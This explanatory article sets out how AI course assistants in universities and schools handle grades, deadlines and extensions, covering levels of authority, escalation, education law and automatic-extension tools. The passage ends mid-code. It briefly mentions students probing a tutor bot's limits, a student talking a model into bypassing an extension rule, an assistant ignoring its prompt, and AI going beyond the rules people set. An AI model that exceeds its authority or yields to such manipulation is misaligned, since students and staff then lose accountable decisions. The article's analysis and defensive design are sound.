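# How AI course assistants should handle authority over grades, deadlines and exceptions

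## What course assistants can do, and which decisions are at stake

An AI course assistant is an AI system that serves the students or staff of a particular course. Most use a large language model, the kind of software behind general chatbots, together with course documents such as the syllabus, assignment sheets and marking criteria. Some answer students' questions or tutor them. Others draft marks for an instructor to review, and a few can change course settings, including due dates. An assistant's operator is the party that configures it, usually an institution or an instructor, and its user is the person who talks to it, often a student.

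Course staff regularly make small decisions, such as whether to give a student two more days, raise the mark on a question, or excuse a missed exam when the student has a doctor's note. They have the authority to do this, meaning that an instructor or institution has given them the right to make decisions that count. Authority is separate from the ability to decide well. A classmate may judge an essay better than a tired teaching assistant does, but still has no authority to grade it. Likewise, an AI assistant's skill is not enough to determine which decisions it should make.

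People can easily overestimate how many courses have such tools. Instructure owns Canvas, a learning management system (the website where a course keeps its materials, submissions and grades). *Higher Ed’s AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reports that no AI tool ranked in the top 100 when Instructure analysed in 2026 which outside tools universities had connected to Canvas most often. The ranking leaves out the AI features that Instructure has built into Canvas, which include the ones with the most power over a course.

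### Assistants that answer questions

The simplest working example is Arizona State University's *Syllabot*. An instructor uploads a syllabus, and perhaps a schedule, some policy pages or a rubric (the list of criteria for marking work). Students can then ask when the midterm is or what happens to late work. Setup takes 20 to 30 minutes and requires no programming. The university advises instructors to test the bot with realistic questions before releasing it. It says a bad answer probably means the syllabus has a gap, which instructors should fix before uploading the document and asking again. When a due date changes, someone has to remember to update the bot, which takes a few minutes.

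Arizona State argues that relying on uploaded documents greatly reduces hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. That is plausible, but it doesn't prevent errors that come from outdated documents. If a deadline changes and the document isn't updated, the bot will repeat the old deadline and the student may miss the new one.

*Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes PeteChat, a tutor for an undergraduate Python course at Purdue University. The team built it by fine-tuning an open model, that is, training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. In autumn 2025, before adding any guardrails, they logged 31 conversations containing 142 student messages. Some of PeteChat's replies gave outdated or incorrect course information. The team also sorted the student messages by main purpose, and 19 of them (13.4%) tested the system's boundaries.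 In conversations about homework, 11 of 50 messages did so. Another ten messages asked outright for an answer or solution.

The log covers only 31 conversations from one course, so a few persistent students could account for much of the probing. The researchers also interpreted the probing as attempts to get coursework answers. The log therefore doesn't show how hard students would push an assistant for marks or extra time, though they would probably push at least as hard.

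The redesigned PeteChat answers logistics questions by finding the relevant passage in the syllabus or announcements, showing when that source last changed, and telling the student to verify the answer on the course site. Teaching assistants had asked for this disclaimer, partly to protect instructors from blame when information is out of date. The disclaimer is honest, but the student still has to do the checking they were trying to avoid by asking. The team also prompted the model to express doubt, such as "I'm not sure", when it might otherwise make something up. In early testing, this reduced blatantly wrong answers but did not eliminate them. Li, Tan and colleagues have not yet reported how the redesigned system performs with students.

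One of its features comes close to handling grades. Teaching assistants complained that students appeal reflexively, without knowing why they lost points, so the team designed a "Regrade Helper". It retrieves the rubric, explains in plain language which criteria cost the student marks, and asks the student to state why the grading was wrong. It then offers to send the request to a human teaching assistant, who keeps full discretion over the grade. The helper still controls access to that review, so a student with a good case who struggles to put it into words may never get one.

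Instructors often chose tools that answer students' questions when researchers let them design their own AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, to introduce their instructor's design either immediately or a term later. Of the 30 classes whose designs the researchers characterised, 25 had some form of course navigation. That category includes a "concierge" for the syllabus, deadlines and policies, but also tools that explain concepts or help with homework questions, so the number of classes with a deadline assistant may be well below 25.

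Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The trial was too small to separate the effects of different kinds of tool, so it doesn't show whether the concierges contributed to the gain. There is even less evidence on workload. One instructor reported that "fewer students email me about course logistics or come to my office hours". Fewer emails are welcome, but it is less clear whether fewer office visits are good, since a conversation about a deadline is often how an instructor learns that a student is ill or has lost a parent.

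Another instructor in the interviews rewrote the assistant's prompt several times, but it kept answering the discussion questions that students were supposed to answer themselves. Instructions in a prompt evidently do not reliably control what an assistant does.

### Assistants that act, and assistants that mark

Instructure's IgniteAI Agent, a conversational assistant inside Canvas, can carry out tasks there as well as answer questions. The company opened it to administrators in January 2026 and to instructors a few months later. A teacher types a request in ordinary language, and the Agent makes the change. According to Instructure's *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, early users have had it rename course modules, rebuild pages and change due dates across several assignments in one sitting. It works through more than 500 of Canvas's programming interfaces, acts only when prompted, and checks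 in with the user at key points.

The Agent cannot do everything its user can do in Canvas, despite the promise on the same product page. Instructors can modify grades in the gradebook, but Instructure states in its help pages that the Agent won't, because grading "must be handled with utmost sensitivity". The Agent also cannot exceed the permissions of the person using it.

Sources differ on whether the Agent can do bulk work. According to the help page, it can't perform multi-step operations across large sets of content or courses in a single request. But ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026), a market analyst's report from Instructure's conference, describes the Agent restructuring modules across 50 courses at once. The help page is undated and may be older. Both accounts are consistent with the Agent moving several due dates within one course.

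The Agent can affect grades even without access to the gradebook. If a course deducts marks for lateness, moving a due date changes the mark a late submission earns.

A separate Canvas feature, Grading Assistance, does produce scores. The instructor opens a student's written work and presses "Auto-Evaluate", and the software fills in a rating and a comment for each criterion in the rubric. The instructor can change any of them before pressing "Submit Assessment", and the student then sees that the evaluation was AI-assisted. The feature became generally available on 18 April 2026 and is off by default. Instructure says that instructors make the final decisions.

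Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader* lists substantial limits. The feature does not check facts, the credibility of sources, word counts or citation style. It suits essays better than questions with one correct answer, and it has only limited defences against students who try to manipulate it. Instructors must review and approve every score, but submitting a score does not show whether they have read the essay. Arizona State University's engineering school supports a similar tool, *PowerGrader*, which drafts grades and feedback that instructors can edit, accept or override. The accuracy of such marks depends on the model and the task.

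In Canvas, the AI tools that take actions or mark work are for staff, while students get tools that answer questions. Instructure grants the Agent only to people with an administrator, teacher or designer role, according to its *IgniteAI Agent Now Available for Instructors in the U.S. and Latin America*. UC San Diego likewise runs one assistant for students and another for instructors only. So a student cannot at present ask the IgniteAI Agent for an extension, meaning a later deadline for that one student. The student must ask the instructor, who may then have the Agent enter the new date. Hartnell College, in California, lists "managing due dates and extensions" among the Agent's uses. The barrier is mostly policy, since a student-facing assistant connected to the same Canvas functions could grant the extension during the conversation.

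### Five levels of authority

What an assistant can technically change is a poor guide to how much it decides. A more useful scale runs by authority:

- *Inform*: the assistant reports what the rules or records contain, and nothing in the course changes.
- *Recommend*: the assistant proposes an outcome in a particular case, such as a mark, and the proposal has no effect until a person adopts it.
- *Carry out a rule*: the assistant makes a change, but a person has already fixed the outcome, in a published rule or a direct instruction. The assistant only checks that the facts fit.
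- *Decide*: the assistant settles a case that the rules leave open, and the result stands unless a person overturns it.
- *Decide finally*: the assistant settles the case and nobody in the institution will reconsider it.

Syllabot provides information, while Grading Assistance and PowerGrader make recommendations. The IgniteAI Agent carries out instructions, such as a teacher's request to move three deadlines back a week. Automatic extension systems also carry out instructions when they apply published terms to a student's request. The Agent can change far more of a course than Grading Assistance can, but it exercises less judgement in doing so. None of these products makes decisions, as their makers describe them. In practice, though, if an instructor approves every suggested score without reading it, the software is deciding the scores, whatever its settings.

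Deciding differs from carrying out a rule because it involves discretion, which is room to judge a case on its merits where the rules do not settle it. Small differences in wording create discretion. "Two extra days on request" leaves none, while "up to two extra days for a good reason" leaves a lot, because someone must judge which reasons are good. An operator who tells an assistant to apply the second policy has given it the power to decide, perhaps without noticing.

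The views of the people affected roughly follow this scale. In 2026 Instructure surveyed about 1,100 people, including college students, school and university teachers, and parents. Higher Ed Dive reported that they were more willing to accept AI for support tasks, such as finding resources, than for grading or academic decisions. ListEdTech, whose author travelled to the conference at Instructure's expense, reported that 88% to 94% were sceptical of AI for high-stakes grading or academic decisions. Neither account gives a figure for the middle of the scale, where an assistant applies a rule that requires no judgement. People who object to AI grading their essays may well accept it granting a two-day extension that the syllabus already promises.

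### Two reasons to escalate

When an assistant should not decide a matter itself, it can refuse, which means telling the user it won't do what they ask, or escalate, which means passing the case and its facts to a person with authority to decide it. Telling a student to try office hours does not count as escalation, because no one receives the case and the student has to explain it from the beginning.

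An assistant may need to escalate because it is unsure, or because it is sure but lacks authority. For example, it may find a Friday deadline in the syllabus and a Monday deadline in an announcement, and be unable to tell which is current. In another case, it can see that a mark is wrong and could state the right one, but its operator hasn't authorized it to change marks.

An assistant should settle a matter itself only if it has the authority to do so and its estimated chance of being right, *p*, is at least the escalation threshold, *t*. If *t* is 0.9, an assistant with a *p* of 0.7 should escalate the case even if it has authority, and an assistant with a *p* of 0.99 should still escalate if it lacks authority. Better models raise *p*, but only an instructor or institution can change what the assistant has authority to decide.

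Checking the first condition only requires looking up what the operator has allowed. The threshold is less reliable because it depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. Fluent prose is not evidence that the estimate is accurate. In Instructure's survey, 65% of college students and educators worried that AI can sound confident when it is wrong, according to Higher Ed Dive.

What the assistant should hand over also depends on whether it is unsure or lacks authority. If it is unsure, it should say what it can't resolve, such as which of two conflicting documents applies. If it is sure but has no authority, it can send a complete case, possibly with a recommendation, and the person deciding may need only a minute. The assistant should also tell the student the true reason. Saying "I'm not sure" when it means "I'm not allowed to" encourages the student to keep arguing facts that nobody disputes.

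### Six cases

The following cases are invented, but any large course will produce most of them within a term.

1. A student asks when the lab report is due.
2. A student asks for two more days on an assignment. The course's published policy gives everyone an allowance of extra days to use without giving a reason, and this student has enough left.
3. A student's father has died, and the student asks for another week. The same policy applies, but the student has already used up the allowance.
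4. A student notices that the scores on the rubric add up to 78, while the gradebook shows 68.
5. A student believes that an essay deserved a higher grade than it got, and argues the point well.
6. During a tutoring session, a student mentions that a friend wrote the work handed in last week.

The question about the due date only requires the assistant to give information, and the risk is that the information is out of date. The two-day request requires a change to the course. To handle it, the assistant must know the terms of the allowance, how many days the student has left, and the current deadline. If those facts show that the student qualifies, and the operator has authorised the assistant to apply the policy, it can make the change without using discretion.

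The bereavement is different because the published policy, read literally, doesn't allow the extra week. Granting it would be an exception, a decision to depart from a stated rule in a particular case. An assistant might be very confident that the instructor would say yes, which means a high *p*, but it would still have no authority to grant the week. The student would have to wait for a person to approve something that everyone involved expects to be approved. That delay is a real drawback, but so is letting software decide which bereavements justify an exception.

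The adding mistake and the essay dispute both concern a grade but have little else in common. Anyone can check a sum, so an assistant barred from the gradebook must pass the correction on only because it lacks the authority to make it. The essay dispute calls for academic judgement, which requires the opinion of an academic expert. Here the assistant may lack both the authority to change the grade and good grounds for confidence about what the grade should be. A student who argues well could also persuade it that the essay is better than it is.

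In the last case, the student has not asked for anything. The remark could start an integrity case, a formal or informal accusation of cheating, which can do lasting harm. It could also be a joke or a loose description of help the course allows. The assistant was there to tutor, and the student may have spoken freely because no staff member seemed to be listening. If the assistant passes the remark to an instructor, a person still decides whether the student cheated, but the assistant has already decided that someone should hear about it, which is the choice that matters most to the student.

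## The view that people should make every decision

On the strictest view, a course assistant may only inform students and refer their requests to staff. It can tell a student when an essay is due, explain the rubric, and forward a request for a one-week extension with the doctor's note attached. It may not set a mark or grant the extension. It may not refuse the extension either, because a refusal is also a decision, so it must forward even requests that look hopeless.

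The case for leaving decisions to people is strongest for marks. A student who gets 58 for an essay may think 65 was fair, and often nobody can prove either number right. But the institution can assure the student that someone who knows the subject read the essay and judged it. Without such a reader, the mark reflects nobody's judgement, even if an expert would have chosen the same number.

Sir Ian Bauckham heads Ofqual, which regulates school exams and vocational qualifications in England. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, treats marking by trained examiners as something students can legitimately expect. He also argues that a technically perfect marking system could still fail if people don't know who is responsible when it goes wrong. A head of department can ask an instructor to explain an odd mark, and can stop the instructor marking if there are too many odd marks. Bauckham points out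 that even the designers of a language model can't easily explain why it gave an answer a particular mark. This makes it harder for a student to challenge the mark.

The e-Assessment Association, a professional body for people who work on digital assessment, thinks this view overstates how reliable human marking is. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that exam boards use double marking and moderation because examiners get tired and their standards drift. It describes one project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, and the system sent its less confident cases to people.

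That is a good reply to anyone who wants human markers because they are more accurate. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks students should get an expert reading regardless of accuracy, since the confident cases in that project apparently went without one. People who hold the strict view should probably say which of these they believe. If they want accuracy, their view no longer holds once models mark well enough. If they want the reading itself, no agreement figure can refute their view, but they have to explain why students should accept a less accurate mark to get it.

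### Academic judgement in England

English law limits students' ability to challenge their marks, seemingly on the assumption that an expert has read their work. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews complaints that students in England and Wales could not resolve with their universities. Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes a complaint from the OIA's remit "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment", so a student can't ask the OIA to raise an essay's mark from 58 to 65.

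The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* counts a decision as academic judgement only if the matter needs an expert's opinion, so a decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. Marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback normally qualify. The OIA can still look at the facts, the fairness of the procedure, signs of bias, and how the university communicated with the student.

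Jim Dickinson, in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), argues that AI marking could remove this protection. Students can't contest an expert's view of their work, but they can contest whether any expert formed one, because that is a question of fact, which the OIA can examine. A university that lets software mark and has an academic sign off the result might lose its right to dismiss an appeal as a challenge to academic judgement. Dickinson doubts that the signature helps much, citing Ofqual's warnings about uncritical review and an experiment in which Greek teachers didn't correct harsh marks enough when they were labelled as AI's.

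The Act can also be read the opposite way, because it excludes *matters* of academic judgement, and what an essay deserves is arguably such a matter whoever marked it. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* fits Dickinson's reading better, because it defines the term by the expertise of staff and external examiners. The courts have not set a rule for what counts. After *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education*, a dispute about plagiarism, the student's barristers concluded in Gatehouse Law's *Higher education Academic judgment in student appeals* (2013) that no question is automatically one of academic judgement.

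The favourable reading would help universities less than it might appear. Even if the OIA refuses to review the mark itself, it can still ask whether the university followed its own procedure. If the regulations require an examiner and no examiner read the essay, the student has a good complaint. The obvious remedy is for a person to mark the essay again, which is probably what the student wanted.

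The OIA has come closest to the question in a case it summarised in July 2025. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an MBA student who complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful, and that a detection tool had flagged part of the feedback as AI-generated. The student wanted fuller feedback and the work reconsidered. The university replied that nobody had used AI, that markers worked from a standard scheme and a set template, and that the flagged passages read no differently from the rest.

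The OIA rejected the complaint. It found it reasonable for the university to trust the marker's account of how they had marked rather than a detection tool, because such tools can be unreliable. It also noted that the university had double-marked the dissertation and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The rest of the complaint challenged "the marker's academic judgment", which the OIA can't consider.

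The case doesn't test Dickinson's argument, because the university denied using AI and the OIA accepted that. But the university won largely on evidence that people had done the marking, and a university that used AI for the first pass would have less of that evidence. Other cases are unlikely to help yet, because the OIA said when it published the summary that it reviewed only a small number of complaints about AI, nearly all from students whose universities had investigated them for using it.

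The need for academic judgement is a much weaker argument for human control over deadlines. Deciding whether a funeral justifies another week takes tact and some knowledge of the course, but no expertise in the subject. The case for human control must instead rest on responsibility and on a person's ability to notice when a situation is unlike anything whoever wrote the rule had in mind, which is true of many requests for exceptions. In *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, Dyson (2026) reports that Bauckham made a related point about marking, warning that AI can go beyond the rules people set for it, particularly in cases nobody anticipated.

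### What the law requires now

Several legal rules already protect human decisions in education. They mostly concern marks, and each has gaps.

In September 2023, Ofqual told awarding organisations in England that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Its regulations require human judgement in marking, and it worried that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair (Ofqual, 2024). *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), by the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, traces the ban to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". It applies the ban to work that colleges mark themselves as well as to external exams. According to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but said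 that its regulatory approach "remains the same".

The rule covers GCSEs, A levels and apprenticeship assessments, but not university degrees or deadlines. It only rules out AI as the sole marker, which leaves open how much a person has to do. An examiner who reads every script and then compares their marks with the software's clearly satisfies the rule, but someone who approves a screenful of AI marks every minute arguably doesn't.

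The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and it treats certain uses in education as high-risk, including deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, and watching for cheating during tests. A marking assistant would usually count as evaluating learning. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee and override them, and institutions that use them must give that job to competent staff.

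None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for this group to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists education among the affected fields in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system already on the market by the new date gets a grace period, but loses it if its design changes significantly.

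Even in 2028, the Act will require oversight of marking systems, which is weaker than requiring a person to make each decision. A tool that only grants extra days doesn't evaluate learning, so it probably isn't high-risk. The Act's transparency rules still cover such a tool, so students must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that these rules have generally applied since 2 August 2026.

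**Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)**, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU left the GDPR intact when it amended the AI Act.

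Failing a module is plausibly significant enough to require a human decision, but a two-day extension on a weekly problem sheet almost certainly isn't. An extension that determines whether a student passes the year falls between the two, and an institution would be unwise to assume that it doesn't need a human decision.

The word "solely" causes problems here too, although the EU's Court of Justice has read it broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a draft mark that instructors nearly always adopt might itself count as an automated decision. Article 22 is also stricter about health data, which many extension requests contain. A significant decision that uses such data needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Britain loosened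 its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, allowing more automated decisions subject to safeguards, but kept tighter limits for health data.

Among US states, Oklahoma has the most direct rule. The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), in effect since 1 July 2026, bars public schools from using AI as "the primary basis" for grading, discipline, promotion or other high-stakes decisions. School employees remain responsible for any decision that AI informs, and schools may not delegate that responsibility to a system or a vendor.

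The Act also requires an educator to review AI output before anyone uses it in instruction, feedback, assessment or decision-making. Taken literally, that would rule out a chatbot that answers a student's question when no educator is available to review the answer. The State of Oklahoma's *Guidance and Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence in Oklahoma K-12 Schools* (2026) is less strict and calls for a person "at key decision points". It lets AI draft initial assessments, but tells districts to check that a tool can be set up so that it cannot issue grades on its own.

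Oklahoma's guidance is less clear about extensions. It counts a decision as high-stakes if it materially affects a student's educational record, which a two-day extension usually won't. The ban on delegating responsibility is broader and might cover extensions, but a school could argue that the teacher who wrote the extension policy is still responsible for extensions granted under it.

Other states have mostly passed laws about who teaches:

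- Illinois community colleges may not replace a faculty member with AI as the "sole source of instruction", under a law that the Illinois General Assembly put into effect on 1 January 2026. Faculty may still use AI to supplement their teaching.
- In California, the instructor of record for a community college course must be a qualified person, as Inside Higher Ed reported when the bill passed. The governor signed it in July 2024, although nobody seems to have proposed replacing instructors with AI, according to *California Bars AI From Replacing College Instructors*.
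- California extended the idea to public schools in June 2026. Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that legislators dropped much broader restrictions on educational technology and kept the requirement that staff be human.

A college can satisfy all three laws by employing a human instructor who hands the marking to software. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0416*, which the state Senate has passed, would go further for schools by stopping teachers from using AI to assign a score or grade on any task that requires professional judgement. Its wording seems to leave little room for a teacher to start from an AI draft, which Oklahoma allows. In June, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed proposals in South Carolina and West Virginia that would also restrict AI in high-stakes decisions about pupils.

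An automatic two-day extension at a university can therefore fall outside all these rules. Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees, the AI Act's education category probably doesn't cover deadlines, the extension's effect is too small for Article 22 to apply, and the American laws deal with schools or with who teaches. Anyone who wants a person to approve the extension has to argue for human approval on its merits.

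### Wrong information can do the work of a wrong decision

Students act on what an assistant tells them, which undermines the strict view's assumption that informing is safely separate from deciding. Suppose an essay is due on Friday, the assistant says it is due on Monday, and the course deducts 5% for each day late. A student who believes the assistant and submits on Monday loses 15% even though nobody decided that they should.

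Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada passenger, had a similar experience. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within days, and got no refund.

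In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for the information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company is responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct page did not excuse Air Canada, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

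The tribunal's ruling has limited legal authority. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It was my chatbot, not me*, and its ruling doesn't bind courts in England or the United States. The legal scholar Steve Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes. It isn't clear that the chatbot used AI, according to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on that.

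To succeed, Moffatt had to show a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. A student with a wrong due date could meet some of these requirements more easily than others:

- *Duty of care.* The tribunal derived it from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. A fee-paying student looks a lot like a consumer, but a court would have to accept the comparison, and it is weaker where tuition is free.
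- *Reasonable reliance.* Moffatt had no warning that the chatbot might be wrong. PeteChat, the Purdue tutor, tells students to verify its answers on the course site, which makes reliance harder to defend. A warning may not be a complete answer, though, if the university offers the assistant precisely so that students can avoid searching the site.
- *Loss.* Moffatt's was the difference between two fares. Fifteen percent of an essay has no price, and the student would usually rather have the marks than money.

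In England, complaining to the OIA is a better route for the student than a lawsuit. The OIA says that neither the facts of a complaint nor how a university communicates with students involves academic judgement. It can therefore review a complaint about a late penalty that resulted from the assistant's wrong date, even though it couldn't review the essay's mark.

Someone who wants people to make every decision can accept most of this, and they can even find some support in *Moffatt*. The tribunal refused to let a company treat its software as the responsible party, which is close to their argument about marks. In practice, they would want the university to take responsibility for what its assistant says. It should keep a record of each conversation, and a member of staff should normally cancel the penalty when a student relied on a wrong date the assistant gave.

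Honouring the assistant's mistakes protects the student, but it creates a problem for the strict view. If staff always do this, an assistant that mistakenly gives Monday as the deadline for work due earlier has in effect granted an extension, which it has no authority to do. An assistant that only provides information therefore still needs to be accurate.

### Waiting for a person

The other objection concerns delay. The student whose father has died might write at ten on Friday night, two hours before the deadline. The assistant forwards the request at once, but the instructor doesn't read it until Monday morning. Over the weekend the student has to plan as though the deadline still stands, so the delay has the same effect as a refusal. An instructor who agrees on Monday can cancel the late penalty, but the student has already lost the weekend.

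The harm also depends on the student's temperament. A confident student may go to the funeral and risk being refused, while a cautious one may stay up and hand in poor work. External review comes too late to help either of them. The OIA's *Annual Report 2025* describes closing most complaints within six months as an improvement.

One reply is for the department to announce that a request made before the deadline stops the late penalty until someone answers it. The assistant then only has to log the time and tell the student about the policy. This removes much of the fear, although the student still doesn't know whether they will get the full week. The policy may be worth having, but it amounts to a short automatic extension, because anyone who asks on a Friday night gets the weekend, however weak their reason.

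Another reply is to have a member of staff on call for urgent requests. This keeps the decision with a person and gets the student an answer that night, so it is the solution that best fits the view. It costs money, and small departments may not manage it. Someone must also decide which requests are urgent enough to interrupt an evening. If the assistant decides, it gains some influence over who gets help in time.

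Instructors can also decide in advance by publishing an allowance of extra days at the start of term. When a student with days left asks to use two of them, the instructor has already made the decision. Making that student wait until Monday for a reply adds no expert judgement, and the instructor who wrote the policy is responsible either way. When a bereaved student asks for something the policy doesn't offer, the wait at least ends with a judgement from someone who can be held accountable for it.

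## The view that assistants should apply published rules

On the second view, a course assistant should immediately grant any request that clearly fits a published rule, such as an allowance of extra days, and send every other request to staff, who are the only ones allowed to refuse it.

The view mostly concerns deadlines, because no published rule settles what grade an essay deserves. It could still apply to a few grades. For example, if an instructor published a rule that a total must equal the sum of its rubric scores, an assistant could correct a total of 68 that should be 78.

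### Speed, privacy and equal treatment

Requests that a person must read take time, even in a course organised to handle them. CS 61BL's *Deadline Philosophy* sets out the rules for a summer 2025 programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students whose disability accommodations include extensions can get up to two more days with automatic approval. Students who report a family emergency or a health crisis wait one or two business days. The course tells them to submit their best attempt by the original deadline, then keep working as if staff had approved the extension.

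An allowance that requires no reason also protects students' privacy. A student recovering from a miscarriage doesn't have to describe it to a teaching assistant who may be only a year older. Staff benefit too, because they hear fewer of the "often traumatic experiences" that Schwartz, Bohannan and colleagues (2023) describe as an emotional burden on staff in *Developing a Tool to Automate Extensions to Support a Flexible Extension Policy*. Their tool, Flextensions, lets staff hide a student's reason and disability status and still grant the extension. Not asking would protect the student better, because a hidden reason is still stored in a spreadsheet.

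Rules can also make treatment more equal. *Structure and flexibility* (2024), a study of an introductory biology course at Cornell University, argues that instructors' own experiences bias their decisions. An instructor who has never owned a pet may not see why a pet's death should excuse an absence. Some students also never learn that they can ask for more time. The course therefore gave its assignments an ideal due date and a later one that students could use without asking or being penalized.

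Of the course's 347 students, about 78% used the later date, half of them only once. Grades did not differ between students who used it and those who didn't, but the comparison is weak because students chose whether to use it. Cornell's design goes further than most automatic systems. When students have to ask, even a rule that treats every request alike will help confident students more than shy ones.

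### Flextensions, step by step

Teaching assistants in CS 161, Berkeley's computer security course, built the public version of Flextensions in 2022. It used a Google Form, a spreadsheet and a script. UC Berkeley's *Flextensions* and a short paper by Schwartz, Bohannan and colleagues (2024), *Automated Support for Flexible Extensions*, describe how it works:

1. The student fills in a form with eight questions. They cover the student's name and ID, the assignment, the number of extra days, the reason, registration with the campus accessibility programme, and any project partner.
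2. The script copies the answers into the spreadsheet and compares the number of days with a limit the instructor has chosen, such as two.
3. If the request is under the limit, or relates to a disability accommodation, the script approves it. It emails the student and changes that student's deadline in Gradescope, the website where students submit their work.
4. If the request is for longer, the script marks it as pending and notifies staff. The student must then email more details or meet a member of staff before getting the extension.

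Staff use the meeting to check whether something is seriously wrong. UC Berkeley says some students were relieved that their professor hadn't called them in to scold them. The version Schwartz and colleagues described had no way to reject a request, so staff who wanted to refuse one had to tell the student themselves.

Berkeley launched a web application in August 2025 and connected it to Gradescope that November, according to UC Berkeley's *Flextensions Updates*. Instructors can use "Approve" and "Reject" buttons for pending requests, according to UC Berkeley's *Setting Up Flextensions for Instructors*. They can still turn on automatic approval. The form still requires a reason, so students lose some of the privacy that an automatic rule could offer.

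Schwartz and colleagues report that the tool supports thousands of students each semester. According to UC Berkeley, about 90% of requests are "quick and one-time", and students rarely abuse the system. If that is right, staff need to look closely at only about one request in ten.

The 90% figure comes from a January 2024 post that shows no data, and other evidence fits it poorly. Schwartz and colleagues wrote that students "tend to request multi-day long extensions repeatedly". At Cornell, if half the users took the later date once and the rest took it at least twice, the one-time users accounted for at most a third of all uses. Repeat use was easier at Cornell because nobody had to fill in a form, so Berkeley's share of one-time requests could well be higher, but a department still shouldn't plan its staffing around 90%.

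When UC Berkeley published the figure, it had tried Flextensions only in computing and data courses, where software marks most of the work. In an essay course, each late submission can disrupt a marker's schedule, no matter how quickly Flextensions approves the extension.

### Allowances across a university

Some universities have adopted automatic extensions centrally. The terms below come from *Supporting students* (University of Glasgow), *Additional Considerations for Assessment* (University College Dublin, UCD) and *Special Consideration & Short Extension* (UNSW, Australia). At all three, students must apply before the deadline but don't need to provide evidence.

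| University | Automatic extension | Limits | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Glasgow, 2026–27 | 5 working days | Three a year, one per assignment, coursework only | Claim for extenuating circumstances |
| UCD, from September 2026 | Up to 5 working days | No university-wide cap, but modules may set one; no exams or group work | A board reviews documents |
| UNSW | 1 to 7 days, fixed by the course | Only where the course offers it | Staff review documents, usually within 3–5 working days |

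UNSW tells students that the outcome of a short extension request "is always APPROVED", because course staff decided this in advance. The University of Glasgow's rule is more complicated. A new deadline usually can't fall after the class gets feedback, and automatic approval works only if staff label each assessment correctly on the course website. A labelling mistake could instantly give a student the wrong answer.

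Caps exist partly because extensions are popular. The University of Edinburgh's *Adapting ESC (Extensions and Special Circumstances) to support policy changes* describes a plan for three self-certified extensions a year with instant approval. Schools there had seen a steep rise in extensions, which disrupted marking. Students were using them to manage their time. A cap limits this, but Schwartz and colleagues report, from anecdotes, that students with a fixed number of late days find it stressful to choose between using them on a minor task and saving them for a bigger one.

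### A model that gathers facts and code that decides

None of these decisions requires a language model. Flextensions compares two numbers. WebAssign's *Enable Automatic Extensions for Your Class*, the manual for an online homework platform, describes how the software grants extensions on terms set by the instructor. A person can apply such a rule just as mechanically. Python Public Policy's *Grader guide*, written for a New York University course, tells graders to grant any request for one or two days that arrives before the deadline and to escalate all other requests.

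A model is useful for the conversation around the decision. Students write things like "any chance I could hand the lab in on Sunday?", and a form can't answer their follow-up questions. A course assistant could divide the work as follows:

- The model works out which assignment the student means and how many extra days they want, and asks the student to confirm both.
- Ordinary code looks up the deadline and the student's remaining allowance, applies the rule, and changes the due date if the request qualifies.
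- The model tells the student the result and the reason for it.

The code takes the allowance from the course's records, so a student can't gain days by telling the model that they have three left. It also has no input for how sad or persuasive the message is, which matters because models differ in how readily they grant exceptions when they make the decision. The model must not have any other way to change due dates, because a student might talk it into bypassing the rule.

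Suppose a course gives each student six extra days a term, with no more than two on any assignment. The rule might look like this:

```
if (extensions_allowed and request_time <= deadline
        and days >= 1
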